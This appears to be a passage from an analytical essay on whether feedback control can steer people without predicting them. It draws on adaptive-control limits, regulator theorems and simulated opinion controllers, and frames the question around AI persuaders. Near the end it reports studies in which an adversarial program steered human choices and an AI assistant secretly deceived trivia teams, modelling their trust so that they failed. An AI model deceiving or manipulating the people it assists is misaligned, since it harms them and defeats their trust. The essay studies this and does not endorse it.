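Designers often know the form of *f* and lack only the value of one parameter. Guo considers a plant whose response is θ*f*(*y*ₜ), where *f* is a known function that grows like the *b*-th power of the output and θ is an unknown multiplier. If *b* is below 4, the controller can estimate θ from the data and cancel the predicted response. If *b* is 4 or more, every feedback rule leaves some probability that the output grows to infinity faster than exponentially. Guo's proof assumes unbounded random noise. Li and Xie, in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, found the same threshold for bounded noise.

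Without noise there would be no threshold at all. A single turn would reveal θ exactly, and the controller could cancel the response from then on, however steeply *f* grew. Noise leaves a small error in the estimate, and a steep *f* magnifies it. If the noise is about 1 in size, an observation made at output *y*ₜ₋₁ leaves an error in θ of about 1/*y*ₜ₋₁ to the power *b*. The plant multiplies that error by *y*ₜ to the power *b*, so the next output is roughly

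(*y*ₜ/*y*ₜ₋₁)ᵇ

Suppose the output happens to jump from 10 to 1,000. With *b* = 3, the next outputs are about 10⁶, 10⁹, 10⁹ and 1, so the output rises sharply and then falls back. With *b* = 4, they are about 10⁸, 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁸. The controller's estimate of θ improves at each of these steps. Guo points out that the estimates can converge to the true value while the output grows without bound, because each new output magnifies the remaining error.

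Additional unknown numbers make the task harder. If the plant's response has a squared term and a cubed term, each with its own unknown multiplier, no feedback rule works by Guo's criterion, although feedback could handle either term alone. With enough unknown multipliers, feedback can fail for any growth faster than linear. This is why the theorem for a completely unknown *f* allows only linear growth.

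If the exponent *b* is also unknown, the limit falls from 4 to 3√3/2, or about 2.6, even if the designer can confine *b* to a very short interval. Liu (2026) proved this in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*. The limit stays at 4 if *b* must be one of a finite list of known values. Sorting listeners into a few known types would help a persuader in the same way, provided that people really fell into such types.

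Not knowing the input's gain, including its sign, also lowers the limit. *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, 2026) puts the limit for a single power of the output at 3 instead of 4. The controller in that proof first sends a series of test inputs, each much larger than the last, to find out how the plant responds, and then brings the output back down. If a canvasser tested a resident with increasingly extreme remarks, the resident would probably end the conversation before the canvasser could repair the damage.

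### How often the controller has to look

Guo also covers a plant that changes continuously while the controller measures it only at intervals of length *h* and holds the input constant in between. Here *L* limits how fast the plant can move away on its own. Some feedback rule succeeds if *L* × *h* is below log 4, or about 1.39, and none can if it is above 7.53. *Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback* (Ren, Cheng and Guo, 2014) lowers the second limit to about 4.76. Neither theorem covers the range between log 4 and this lower limit.

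A deviation that grows at rate *L* doubles every 0.69/*L* units of time. The condition for success is therefore that the controller measures at least once every two doublings, and control becomes impossible if it measures less than about once every seven doublings. A controller that measures and acts continuously has no such limit, which is why the PID theorems could allow any *L*.

In a live conversation, replies usually come much faster than opinions drift. But if someone writes to the same resident once a month, the resident's view may change several times between letters.

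### Plants with many dimensions

The Xie–Guo constant applies to a plant with a single output. A person has many attitudes, and a message about one may affect others. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026) extends the theorem to any number of outputs that influence one another.

Liu treats the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an input and an adversary then chooses the plant's response. The adversary wins if it drives the state to infinity while keeping its responses consistent with *L*, up to a finite allowance for jumps. For each number of dimensions, *L* has an exact threshold. Below it, a single control rule defeats every adversary. At or above it, the adversary can defeat any rule, even without noise.

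The threshold equals the Xie–Guo constant in one dimension and never rises as dimensions are added. Liu proved that it is at least 1.4 in two dimensions, below 1.141 in a hundred and below 1.020 in a thousand. It always stays above 1, but plants with *L* below 1 need no feedback, so the benefit of feedback almost disappears in high dimensions. With so many directions available, the plant can keep reaching states unlike any it has reached before, so the nearest past state is of little use to the controller.

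The effective number of dimensions may be small if a few of a person's attitudes largely determine the rest. But Liu's controller can push each dimension separately, whereas a persuader has to send one message that affects several attitudes together.

Adding people who all respond alike lowers the limit less than adding dimensions does. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) studies networks whose members all have the same unknown *f* and influence one another with known strengths. If the controller can observe and act on every member, the limit is the Xie–Guo constant divided by the largest total influence on any one member. With a total influence of 2, the limit is about 1.46, whether the network has ten members or a thousand. The controller can also use each member's response as a precedent for the others.

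### Strangers and erratic people

These theorems imply that feedback can work on an unfamiliar system. The nearest-precedent rule starts with no data about the plant and works on every plant with a small enough *L*. A canvasser could likewise start with a stranger, provided the stranger reacts similarly to similar situations. Feedback is harder to use on someone who reacts very differently to nearly identical remarks. If a resident warms to the tram line after one comment on rents and turns against it after almost the same comment, earlier replies are a poor guide to the next one.

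In the model, though, the unknown *f* acts on the plant's present output, and the input is added to the result. "Nearly identical remarks" must therefore mean similar remarks made when the person holds nearly the same view.

The theorems also define failure as growth without limit, which is impossible for a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Xie and Guo note that every bounded *f* has an *L* of zero, so keeping such a plant bounded is trivial, but that their rule still limits how far the plant can miss its target. Once there is a close precedent, the miss is at most a little more than *c* plus twice the largest noise. If random influences shift a person's belief by up to 5 points and there are no jumps, the rule keeps the belief within about 10 points of the target. If the person's response can also jump by 40 points, the guarantee widens to about 50 points, which is almost useless on that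 scale. For persuasion, this limit on accuracy matters more than the Xie–Guo constant.

### Assumptions that favour the controller

Xie and Guo deliberately gave the controller a strong position, so that any failure would be due to ignorance of the plant and not to a weak grip on it. A persuader has few of the same advantages:

- The input acts directly on the output, one unit for one unit, so the designer knows both its sign and its strength.
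- The input can be as large as the rule requires. A persuader cannot make an argument a thousand times stronger.
- The controller observes the output itself. A persuader sees only replies.
- The function *f* never changes, and it depends only on the present output. A person remembers earlier remarks. According to Guo's survey, if the response depends on the last two outputs, control is impossible from an *L* of about 1.8, and with three outputs from about 1.4.
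- The controller has as many turns as it needs, and the output may travel a long way before it settles.

Because of these advantages, the positive theorems do not show that a persuader would succeed. The impossibility theorems carry over to harder versions of the same problem, since a controller that fails with these advantages would also fail without them. However, they are worst-case results, meaning that every controller fails on some plant in the class, and a particular person may be much easier to steer than that plant.

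The plant also has no aims of its own. In *Feedback and Uncertainty*, a lecture to control engineers, Guo (2019) warned that social and economic systems may pursue their own objectives, and that such systems may not fit the traditional framework of control theory or game theory.

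## Does steering a system require the ability to predict it?

The nearest-precedent rule relies on a small prediction every turn, that the plant will respond as it did the last time it was in a similar state. Some people think all control depends on prediction in this way, so a system can be controlled only as far as it can be predicted. If so, nobody can steer a person whom nobody can predict.

Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, also presents AI Impacts' argument that unpredictability may protect people from manipulation, and commenters argued both sides. One answered that chaotic systems are "steerable" because tiny pushes have large effects later, so someone who knows the system's laws and present state can direct it with very little force. Critics replied that anyone who knew those things precisely could also predict the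 system. One generalized this, writing that there is "no ability of an agent to control beyond that agent's ability to predict". Another accepted that chaotic systems can be steered, "but only with ongoing intervention", since a chaotic system stops following the controller's intended course once the controller loses contact with it.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Part of the disagreement is about what "predict" means. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives an example from chess. Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish 17 can easily predict that it will win, but can't predict its moves, because that would take as much skill as the program has.

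Stockfish does not need to predict which moves a weaker opponent will choose, as long as it has a good answer to each. It does calculate what would follow from many possible moves, which it can do because the rules of chess are fixed. A persuader has no such rules. Chess therefore shows that control is possible without a forecast of the opponent's choices, but not that it is possible without any knowledge of consequences.

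The designer in the turn-by-turn example needed even less knowledge. They could not have said whether the opening plan would produce 3 or 18, but they could say in advance that eight corrections would cut the error to about a tenth or less. The commenter's rule is true in the sense that anyone who can reliably bring about a result can also predict it. But here the designer could predict the result only because they could steer the system toward it, and they did not need the prediction beforehand.

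### Must a good regulator be a model?

The best-known argument that control requires a model comes from cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that regulating a complex system well requires making a model of it, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which means that the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator to achieve this has one fixed action for each state of the system.

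The proof is short. Suppose that a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and that the two actions lead to different outcomes. The regulator could make the outcomes less varied by shifting its choices toward one of the two, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without changing the result.

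A canvasser who follows the theorem would give one answer to residents who worry about rent and another to residents who worry about delays. Conant and Ashby call this list of responses a model because each response corresponds to a state of the system, but the list contains no prediction of what any resident will do. They accept that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, although they call those regulators unnecessarily complex.

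Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem proves only that the regulator's actions follow a fixed rule, which they do not accept as meaningful evidence of a model. The rule could even prescribe the same action in every state. The theorem also uses an odd measure of success, the reduction of entropy in the outcomes. By that measure, a canvasser who insults every resident and always has the door slammed succeeds completely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, add that the theorem relies on premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

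Conant and Ashby considered feedback but gave it a minor role. Their example is a cow in cold air. Feedback corrects its temperature when its blood cools and its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. Usually, though, nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold first, and it warms itself before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby call correction by feedback "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it acts only after an error has occurred, but this drawback matters little in many conversations.

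Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator. They count an agent as a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states of the agent and its environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can use this set to attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in a given internal state, the observer credits it with believing that the environment is in one of the states the set pairs with that internal state. For example, a thermostat whose heater is on might be credited with believing that the room is between 19 and 22 °C. Virgo and colleagues proved that such beliefs always change consistently with what the agent does and senses.

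The beliefs can be trivial, though. A doorstop also meets the definition, but it has only one internal state, so the observer must always credit it with the same belief. A detective ruling out suspects is at the other extreme, since the attributed beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice that designers should always begin by building a model. An observer can describe any successful persuader as having a model of the listener, even one reciting a fixed speech that happens to work, so the description does not show that the persuader can predict anything.

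### What a controller has to contain

Control theorists have a more specific result, the internal model principle. It applies to controllers that remove the error completely and continue to do so if the plant's properties change somewhat. Such a controller must use feedback and contain a model of whatever generates the target and the disturbances. According to *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, Francis and Wonham proved the principle for linear systems in the mid-1970s. Wonham (2018) gives a later account in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*.

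Once the error is zero, a feedback controller receives no new correction, but it must still cancel the disturbance, so it has to be able to generate the cancelling signal by itself. Wonham's example is the integral term in PID control, which is a model of a constant because it can hold any constant value without further input. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls every day, the controller would need a component that oscillates with the same period, although the designer would not have to know the size of the swings in advance.

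The turn-by-turn example works the same way. A disturbance that fell by 0.5 every turn left the least responsive plant 2 units short, because a single running total keeps rising only while some error remains. If the designer also adds 0.05 times the sum of all past errors to each correction, the rule can produce a steady rise without any remaining error, and the shortfall disappears. This change requires knowing the disturbance's pattern, but nothing more about the plant.

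The design in *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) separates these two kinds of knowledge even more clearly. Engineers can use noisy data to compute controllers for a group of interacting agents without knowing the equations of the systems under control, but they must know the equations that generate the disturbances.

Suppose a resident's sister argues against the tram line every Sunday. A canvasser who wanted to keep the resident's support perfectly steady would have to anticipate the sister's weekly arguments, but would not have to predict what the resident will say. Few persuaders need support to be that steady. Wonham notes that feedback without an internal model can still make the error small, but only with a high gain. For a canvasser, that would mean reacting strongly to every slight sign of doubt, which might annoy the resident.

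The principle also depends on technical conditions. *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* points out that a system that outputs zero for every input needs no model. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues examined a more general version of the theorem and found one of its assumptions hard to motivate.

### Agents with one goal and agents with many

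Richens and colleagues make a stronger case for models. They consider an agent that can see the full state of its environment and receives goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. A table of these probabilities is a world model, because anyone who had it could simulate the environment.

A goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent must reach in order. The agent may make mistakes, but for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

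Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent are enough to reconstruct the environment's probabilities. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and *P̂* is the reconstructed value, then for any *n* above 1

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.75 at depth 2, which is too loose a limit to be useful. It falls to 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned accurately how its environment responds.

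The reconstruction works by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose that a remark about rent softens a sceptical resident with probability 0.7, and that the agent can try it ten times, always from the same starting mood. It may aim to succeed either more than *r* times or at most *r* times. When *r* is small, a competent agent chooses "more than *r*". At *r* = 7 it switches to "at most *r*", from which an observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7. The agent need not calculate that number. Richens and colleagues stress that they have proved only that the agent's choices contain this information, not that the agent uses it for planning.

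They also tested the method on agents that learned to act in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions. The reconstructed probabilities were still accurate on average if the agent did well on most of the long goals.

The result is very different for goals that the agent must reach with its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is perfect at such goals put no limits on any of the probabilities. The agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. A canvasser who just wants the next reply to be friendlier needs to know only that talking about rent works better than talking about journey times. The canvasser would make the same choice whether talking about rent worked 60% or 90% of the time.

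The canvasser in the tram example is close to this one-step agent. After each reply, the canvasser picks the remark that seems most likely to bring the resident nearer to agreement. This is enough if every stage brings the resident closer. A swindler may have to win the victim's trust, find out about their savings and then invent an emergency. Some useful moves, such as turning down a first offer of money, initially take the swindler further from the goal, so an agent that only reduces the present error would never make them.

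A swindler who has memorized one routine may not need a world model. The proof requires success at many different goals, and the swindler pursues only one. The theorem applies to a persuader who can take on new goals and reach them through many steps, as a capable general-purpose AI model might.

Such a persuader still could not predict an individual reply. A world model gives the chances of various replies to a remark, so the persuader can know that a remark works seven times in ten without knowing whether it will work this time. The persuader also cannot see the listener's state directly, whereas the agents that Richens and colleagues studied can see the state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at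 random, so a persuader still needs a model when the listener's beliefs are hidden. Richens and colleagues expect that where nobody can learn a good enough model beforehand, an agent will have to do some of its learning while it acts, at whatever speed the environment responds.

### What an answer is worth

Feedback can replace a forecast only as far as the replies are informative. Information theory measures this in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely possibilities has three. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

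closed-loop reduction ≤ best open-loop reduction + information gathered

A controller can reduce uncertainty about a system's state with or without observing the system first. Each bit of information it gathers by observing can increase that reduction by at most one bit over open-loop control, which acts without observing.

Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. Without looking, the controller cannot make the final position any more certain, because flipping an unknown position gives another unknown position. If it looks first, it gains one bit of information and can flip the switch only when it is at 1. The switch then always ends at 0, which removes the one bit of uncertainty about its position.

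The example extends to a hidden dial with eight equally likely positions. The controller can turn the dial by any number of steps, and its goal is to leave the dial at zero. Before turning it, the controller may ask yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining positions, such as "Is it in the upper half?"

| Answers received | Positions still possible | Uncertainty left | Best chance of ending at zero |
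|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 bits | 1 in 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 bits | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 bits | Certain |

The same arithmetic applies to a canvasser if a resident has one of eight equally likely worries, each with a different good answer. After three well-chosen yes-or-no questions, the canvasser can give the right answer without having predicted any of the replies. A yes-or-no reply provides a full bit of information only if the canvasser could not predict it at all. Asking "Is it rent?" provides just 0.54 bits on average, because the answer is no seven times out of eight. An open question can provide more than one bit, and if the resident names the worry, that one reply provides all three.

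Unreliable replies provide less information. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* repeats the switch example with a sensor that is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong one time in ten, each reading provides 0.53 bits by their formula. At that rate, a canvasser would need at least six yes-or-no answers to get roughly the three bits that three honest answers provide.

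They also considered a sensor that shows only which block of a scale the system is in. Suppose a resident's support could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the replies show only which quarter of the scale it is in. Even a canvasser who could shift the resident's view by any chosen amount would still know it only to within a 25-point range after one correction.

Some actions need little information because they lead to the same result from many starting points. A fire alarm sends people out of a building whatever they were doing. In the bound, this counts as open-loop reduction. A persuader gains little from listening if one message works on nearly everyone, but depends heavily on the replies if each message works only on some listeners.

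### Steering a chaotic system

Touchette and Lloyd also applied their bound to chaos, with the equation

next *x* = *rx*(1 − *x*)

When *r* is 3.7825, *x* jumps about chaotically between 0 and 1. At one value, about 0.7355, *x* would stay put if nothing disturbed it, but a small error near this value grows by 78% on each step.

Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller that used a method invented by Ott, Grebogi and Yorke. The controller waits until *x* happens to come close to 0.7355, then changes *r* in proportion to the remaining distance. With the chosen settings, it never changes *r* by more than about 2%, which is enough to make a small error shrink by 58% on each step instead of growing. The controller held *x* near the target from step 50 to step 150, and the erratic jumps returned as soon as they switched it off.

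The commenters who called chaotic systems steerable were therefore right, provided that the controller keeps measuring. If uncertainty would otherwise grow by half a bit per step, the controller has to gather at least half a bit of information per step to stop the growth. Its designer has to know where the balance point is and which way a change in *r* moves *x*, but the controller does not forecast where *x* would go if left alone. The rule that control cannot exceed prediction holds only if the designer's knowledge counts as prediction.

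Other commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post apply this to people. One compares the problem to pinball, where an expert keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and avoids the more chaotic areas. A canvasser might likewise avoid subjects that make the resident's reactions erratic. Another finds it mildly reassuring that influence over a chaotic mind would need constant renewal, since a nature retreat would then be enough to clear it. But this depends on whether beliefs behave chaotically. Chaos in some parts of the brain does not imply that an opinion about trams will change by itself once the canvasser has gone.

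### Four things a persuader might know

When people ask whether a persuader can predict someone, they may have any of four kinds of knowledge in mind.

Every correction depends on knowing the direction of response, meaning whether a remark will bring the listener closer or drive them away. An adaptive controller can sometimes discover this direction while steering.

A persuader may also know how people in general respond, including how hard it is safe to push, which answers suit which worries, and which steps usually have to come first. The canvasser can learn this from other residents before ringing the bell. A simple correction rule needs only rough limits of this kind, while long plans toward many different goals need much more.

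Steering also depends on knowing the person's present state, such as what the resident now believes and worries about. Feedback is one way to get this knowledge, so using it doesn't remove the need to know. Touchette and Lloyd's bound implies that a canvasser who learns nothing from the replies can do no better than the best fixed speech.

The person's future is what the resident will say next, or think next week. Feedback makes only this last kind of knowledge unnecessary, because the canvasser can wait for the reply and then respond to it. But if the resident will shut the door after one wrong remark, the canvasser has to predict the reaction before speaking, because there will be no later turn in which to correct a mistake.

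## What happens when engineers design controllers for human attitudes and behaviour?

Some engineers have designed feedback controllers in which the plant is a person or a group of people. Their designs show how much a controller has to know about people to steer them. Most of these controllers have run only in simulation, where the designer writes the equations for both the person and the controller, so the simulated person cannot do anything the designer left out.

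### A reward that rises until the child accepts

Vanderwater and Davison (2011), in *Using Rewards to Change a Person's Behavior*, designed a controller for a parent who wants a child to eat vegetables. The input is the money the parent offers each evening for eating them at the next day's supper. The output is one number for the child's behaviour, positive if the child eats the vegetables and takes the money, and negative if the child refuses.

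The simulated child follows three psychological theories. Under the theory of planned behaviour, the child's behaviour depends on its attitude to vegetables plus its attitude to the reward. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done, so a child who turns down money to eat vegetables dislikes them more afterwards, and a child who takes it dislikes them less. According to overjustification theory, paying people for something they already like makes them like it less.

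The parent does not need to know any of this. Vanderwater and Davison rearranged the equations so that the reward affects behaviour linearly and the child's attitude to vegetables counts as a disturbance. They showed that there is a limit to how fast this disturbance can change. In their main simulation, dissonance moves the attitude by at most 15 units a day.

To keep up with an attitude that may drift steadily, the controller has two integrators, one adding up the errors and the other adding up those totals. In practice the parent applies one rule:

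tonight's offer = last night's offer + last night's change + *K* × (yesterday's error − *a* × the error the day before)

If the rule gives a negative number, the parent offers nothing. In the simulation, *K* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.95, the child's behaviour starts at −40, and the target is 20. By the paper's equations, the offer rises from $24 to $49, when the child first eats the vegetables. It peaks at about $77 and eventually settles at $20.

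An offer of $20 every night from the start fails completely because it is too small to overcome the child's initial dislike. The child refuses, and each refusal deepens the dislike. Fixed targets can also backfire with real people. Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, point to growing evidence that a fixed daily step goal can discourage people, who walk no more than before or even less.

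The parent needs to know that money pushes behaviour in the right direction, and roughly how much the child values it. With the settings above, the linear part of the loop stays stable even if a dollar is worth almost two and a half times as much to the child as the designers assumed. The measurements can also be crude. When the simulated parent could tell only whether behaviour was above or below the target, the result was similar, except that behaviour kept oscillating around it.

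Vanderwater and Davison proved that, in a simplified version of the model, the offer eventually becomes large enough for the child to accept. They conjectured from simulations that behaviour then settles at the target. They did not test the controller on a family, and a real child might notice that refusing raises the next offer.

Even in the simulation, the controller succeeds only in the narrow sense that its error is zero. The child ends up with no liking for vegetables, and the parent has to keep giving rewards. A parent who wanted to change the child's tastes would have failed.

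### Opinions with an anchor

Several controllers for opinions build on the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person in a network has an opinion between 0 and 1. At every step, people average the opinions around them, usually including their own, but their initial opinion acts as an anchor and pulls them back:

next opinion = (1 − λ) × weighted average of current opinions + λ × initial opinion

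The number λ measures stubbornness. Someone with λ = 1 never moves, and someone with λ = 0 has no anchor.

Suppose a resident's support for the tram line starts at 0.3, with λ = 0.2, and the average gives 75% weight to the resident's current opinion and 25% to the canvasser's message. If the canvasser argues for full support at every turn, the resident's support levels off at 0.65. To hold it at 0.5, the canvasser has to keep sending a message of 0.7. Once the canvasser leaves, the resident's support drifts back toward 0.3, closing a fifth of the remaining gap at each step.

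This limits what feedback can do. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, derived the highest and lowest opinion at which a constant message can hold each person in such a network. Integral action does not move opinions past these limits, because the message is already as extreme as the scale allows.

Sprenger and colleagues used the model to compare two recommendation systems. Both show everyone the same item at each step and are designed to maximise engagement. People are more likely to engage with an item close to their own opinion. The model-free system recommends an item at the average of everyone's current opinions. The model-based system is given every influence weight and every λ, and plans 50 steps ahead.

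In 1,000 simulations of 20-person networks, the model-based system always did slightly better than the simple rule. Sprenger and colleagues expect it to do worse in practice, since nobody could measure a real network as precisely as it requires. Neither system was designed to change people's opinions, but both did. In the sparsest networks the average shift was only 0.5%, but the largest was above 90% under both systems.

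Knowing the model mattered much more in a six-person network with one extremist, who held an opinion of 0 and never changed it. The other five started between 0.59 and 0.83 and ignored the extremist. No single item could suit both the extremist and the other five, so the model-based system moved the five toward the extremist until one item suited everyone better. It ended with a 57% better engagement score than the model-free system and shifted opinions by 24.9% more on average.

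This comparison favours the model-free system in two ways. The system has exact measurements of every opinion, which a persuader never has. It also only follows opinions, whereas a persuader who wants everyone at 0.9 has to steer them toward that set point and cannot just recommend the average.

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, let the designer choose the system's objective. They use a related model with several topics and an anchor for each person's inner beliefs. The objective rewards engagement and penalises polarisation, moving people away from where they would otherwise have settled, and pushing content too hard. The system has access to the whole network and every opinion.

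The system provably behaves well if the weight on engagement is small enough compared with the penalties. For example, if the penalties on opinions add up to 1 and the penalty on pushing content is also 1, any engagement weight below 2 is safe. In worked examples with too much weight on engagement, opinions grew without limit, or no best recommendation existed. Although real opinions are bounded, the examples show that a controller can optimize its objective perfectly and still do serious harm if the designer chose the objective badly.

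### Learning who influences whom

*Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization* (Zhang, Wahlberg and Zhang, 2026) drops the assumption that the controller is given the network. Its model has no anchor, and social influence saturates, so each further push has less effect. The controller is given the shape of this response but has to estimate the strength of each connection while it steers. It acts on its latest estimates and adds small random variations to improve those estimates.

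Under certain conditions, the estimates provably converge to the true values, and the controller's performance approaches that of one that knew them from the start. In a simulation with four people, a leader could directly influence only one of them. Over time, each person came to take the same side of the issue, for or against, as they would have under a fully informed controller.

The method is slow, since its random variations take 256 steps to shrink to half their original size. It also relies on measuring all four opinions directly at every step, whereas a canvasser gets a few replies from one resident and none from the resident's friends.

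### An input that can stop

In the Friedkin–Johnsen example, the canvasser's influence fades once the canvasser leaves, but the controller in Raineri, Ye and Zino (2026), *On a Closed-Loop Controller for the Coevolutionary Model of Actions and Opinions*, can eventually stop. Each simulated person has an opinion and takes one of two actions, such as driving or using public transport. People prefer to act like their neighbours and in line with their own opinions. Everyone starts firmly on one side, and the controller broadcasts to selected people to move everyone to the other.

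The controller first calculates a group of people to broadcast to that is large enough to get everyone else to switch. At regular intervals, it checks whether it could stop broadcasting to one of them without anyone switching back or the overall change stalling. If so, it drops that person from the group.

Raineri and colleagues tested this on a map of real social contacts among 84 people in a village in Malawi, although the opinions and actions were simulated. The feedback version needed up to 50% less broadcasting than a version that kept the same targets throughout, and everyone changed their action just as quickly. On random networks with less structure, the reduction was only about 5%.

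The controller can stop because these people have no anchor. Once everyone has switched, they keep one another from switching back, just as they once kept one another on the original side. If the controller stops too early, some may switch back. Whether a persuader can ever stop therefore depends on what would pull the listener back, and the two models make opposite assumptions about that.

The controller also needs far more information and power than most persuaders have. It requires knowledge of the whole network, and the people it targets hear its broadcast instead of their friends' opinions, although they still see what their friends do.

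### Steering by "better" or "worse"

The controller in Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), *Human-in-the-loop*, needs much less information. It sets a building's temperature without a model of the building or of what the occupant likes. At each step it makes a small random change, and the occupant reports whether they prefer the new conditions to the previous ones. If so, the controller moves a little further in that direction, and if not, it moves the other way.

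The occupant was a simulation based on a standard formula for thermal comfort, and it sometimes gave the wrong answer, especially when the two conditions were almost equally comfortable. The temperature, averaged over 20 runs, still approached the ideal. Wang and colleagues proved that the method gets close to the best setting if comfort has a single, well-defined peak and the building settles quickly enough after each change.

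A persuader could use the same method to find out which way to correct, by varying the message slightly and watching whether the listener responds more favourably. But this system controls the room's temperature and uses the occupant as a sensor. It looks for the temperature the occupant already prefers, so the occupant has no reason to resist or answer dishonestly. A persuader who followed the listener's preferences in the same way might end up agreeing with the listener.

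### Trials with people

Rivera applies control engineering to health and family support, where practitioners already use feedback rules. In one hypothetical programme, counsellors visit families whose children are at risk of behavioural problems. Every three months, they assess how well the parents are coping. They visit weekly if the parents are coping very badly, less often as the parents improve, and not at all once the parents reach the goal.

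In Rivera's simulation, this rule gets the family to the goal unless something steadily wears the parents down. In that case the family stops short, just as the room under proportional control settled below 20 °C. Rivera proposes model predictive control, which uses a model of the family's response to plan visits several steps ahead.

*Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention* is the protocol for YourMove, a randomised trial that uses control engineering to keep adapting walking support to each person. The trial compares this support with a programme similar to what employers now offer, and its main measure is minutes of moderate to vigorous activity per week after 12 months. The hypothesis is that the adaptive group will be more active. Even if it is, feedback may not be the reason, because people in that group also learn to experiment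 with their own habits.

Marão Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2026), in *Leveraging systems and control theory for social robotics*, tested a controller on ten people at Delft University of Technology. Each participant solved chess puzzles in the company of Nao, a small humanoid robot. After each puzzle, the controller selected one of six difficulty levels for the next one and whether Nao would perform briefly, such as by dancing or pretending to be an elephant, which gave 12 possible inputs.

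This controller relied heavily on a model. During two sessions of about an hour, participants repeatedly rated their own beliefs, goals and emotions, and the researchers fitted a separate model to each person. In the third session, the controller used that model to predict the effect of all 12 inputs. It then picked the one most likely to keep the participant from feeling bored, frustrated or keen to give up, and to make the puzzle feel neither too easy nor too hard. The model's predictions were reasonably good, with a typical error of about 13% of the scale on data held back from the fitting.

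Each participant also spent 35 minutes with a simpler controller, half of them before the model-based one and half after. With the model-based controller, participants reported less boredom, by 16% of the scale, and were less inclined to skip puzzles or quit, but their frustration did not change. Of these four results, only the one on boredom would remain significant after a standard correction for testing several outcomes. Neither the engagement ratings after each session nor the scores from a camera system differed significantly, though the camera system was poorly suited to people looking at a screen. When asked to compare the two sessions, seven of the ten participants said the model-based controller had engaged them more.

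The experiment does not show that the model was necessary, because the simpler controller picked its inputs at random. A fairer comparison would have been a basic feedback rule that gives harder puzzles to people who say they are bored and easier ones to people who say they are frustrated. Participants answered questions about both during the third session, so the rule could have used their answers.

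Experiments in which the controller works against people's interests are closer to manipulation. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to imitate how people had played simple laboratory games. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the imitation, and tested the adversary on people. In one game, players repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary decided when each would give a reward. It had to assign both options the same number of rewards overall, but it could time them in response to the player's choices. Players picked the option the adversary was steering them towards about 70% of the time.

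*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) later applied a similar idea to teams. Three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant, unaware that it was trying to make them fail. The assistant used a model of how the people's trust in their teammates changed to influence the group's decisions. One version of the model was based on earlier theory and another was learned from data, and the assistant harmed the teams' performance with both.

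### Which controllers needed a model?

| Controller | Tried on | What it knew about people beforehand | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderwater and Davison | A simulated child | Roughly how much they value money | Eating vegetables |
| Sprenger and colleagues, model-free | Simulated networks | Only that they prefer items close to their own opinion | Engagement |
| Sprenger and colleagues, model-based | Simulated networks | Every influence weight and anchor | Engagement |
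| Mariano and Frasca | Numerical examples | Every influence weight and anchor | A balance of engagement and polarisation |
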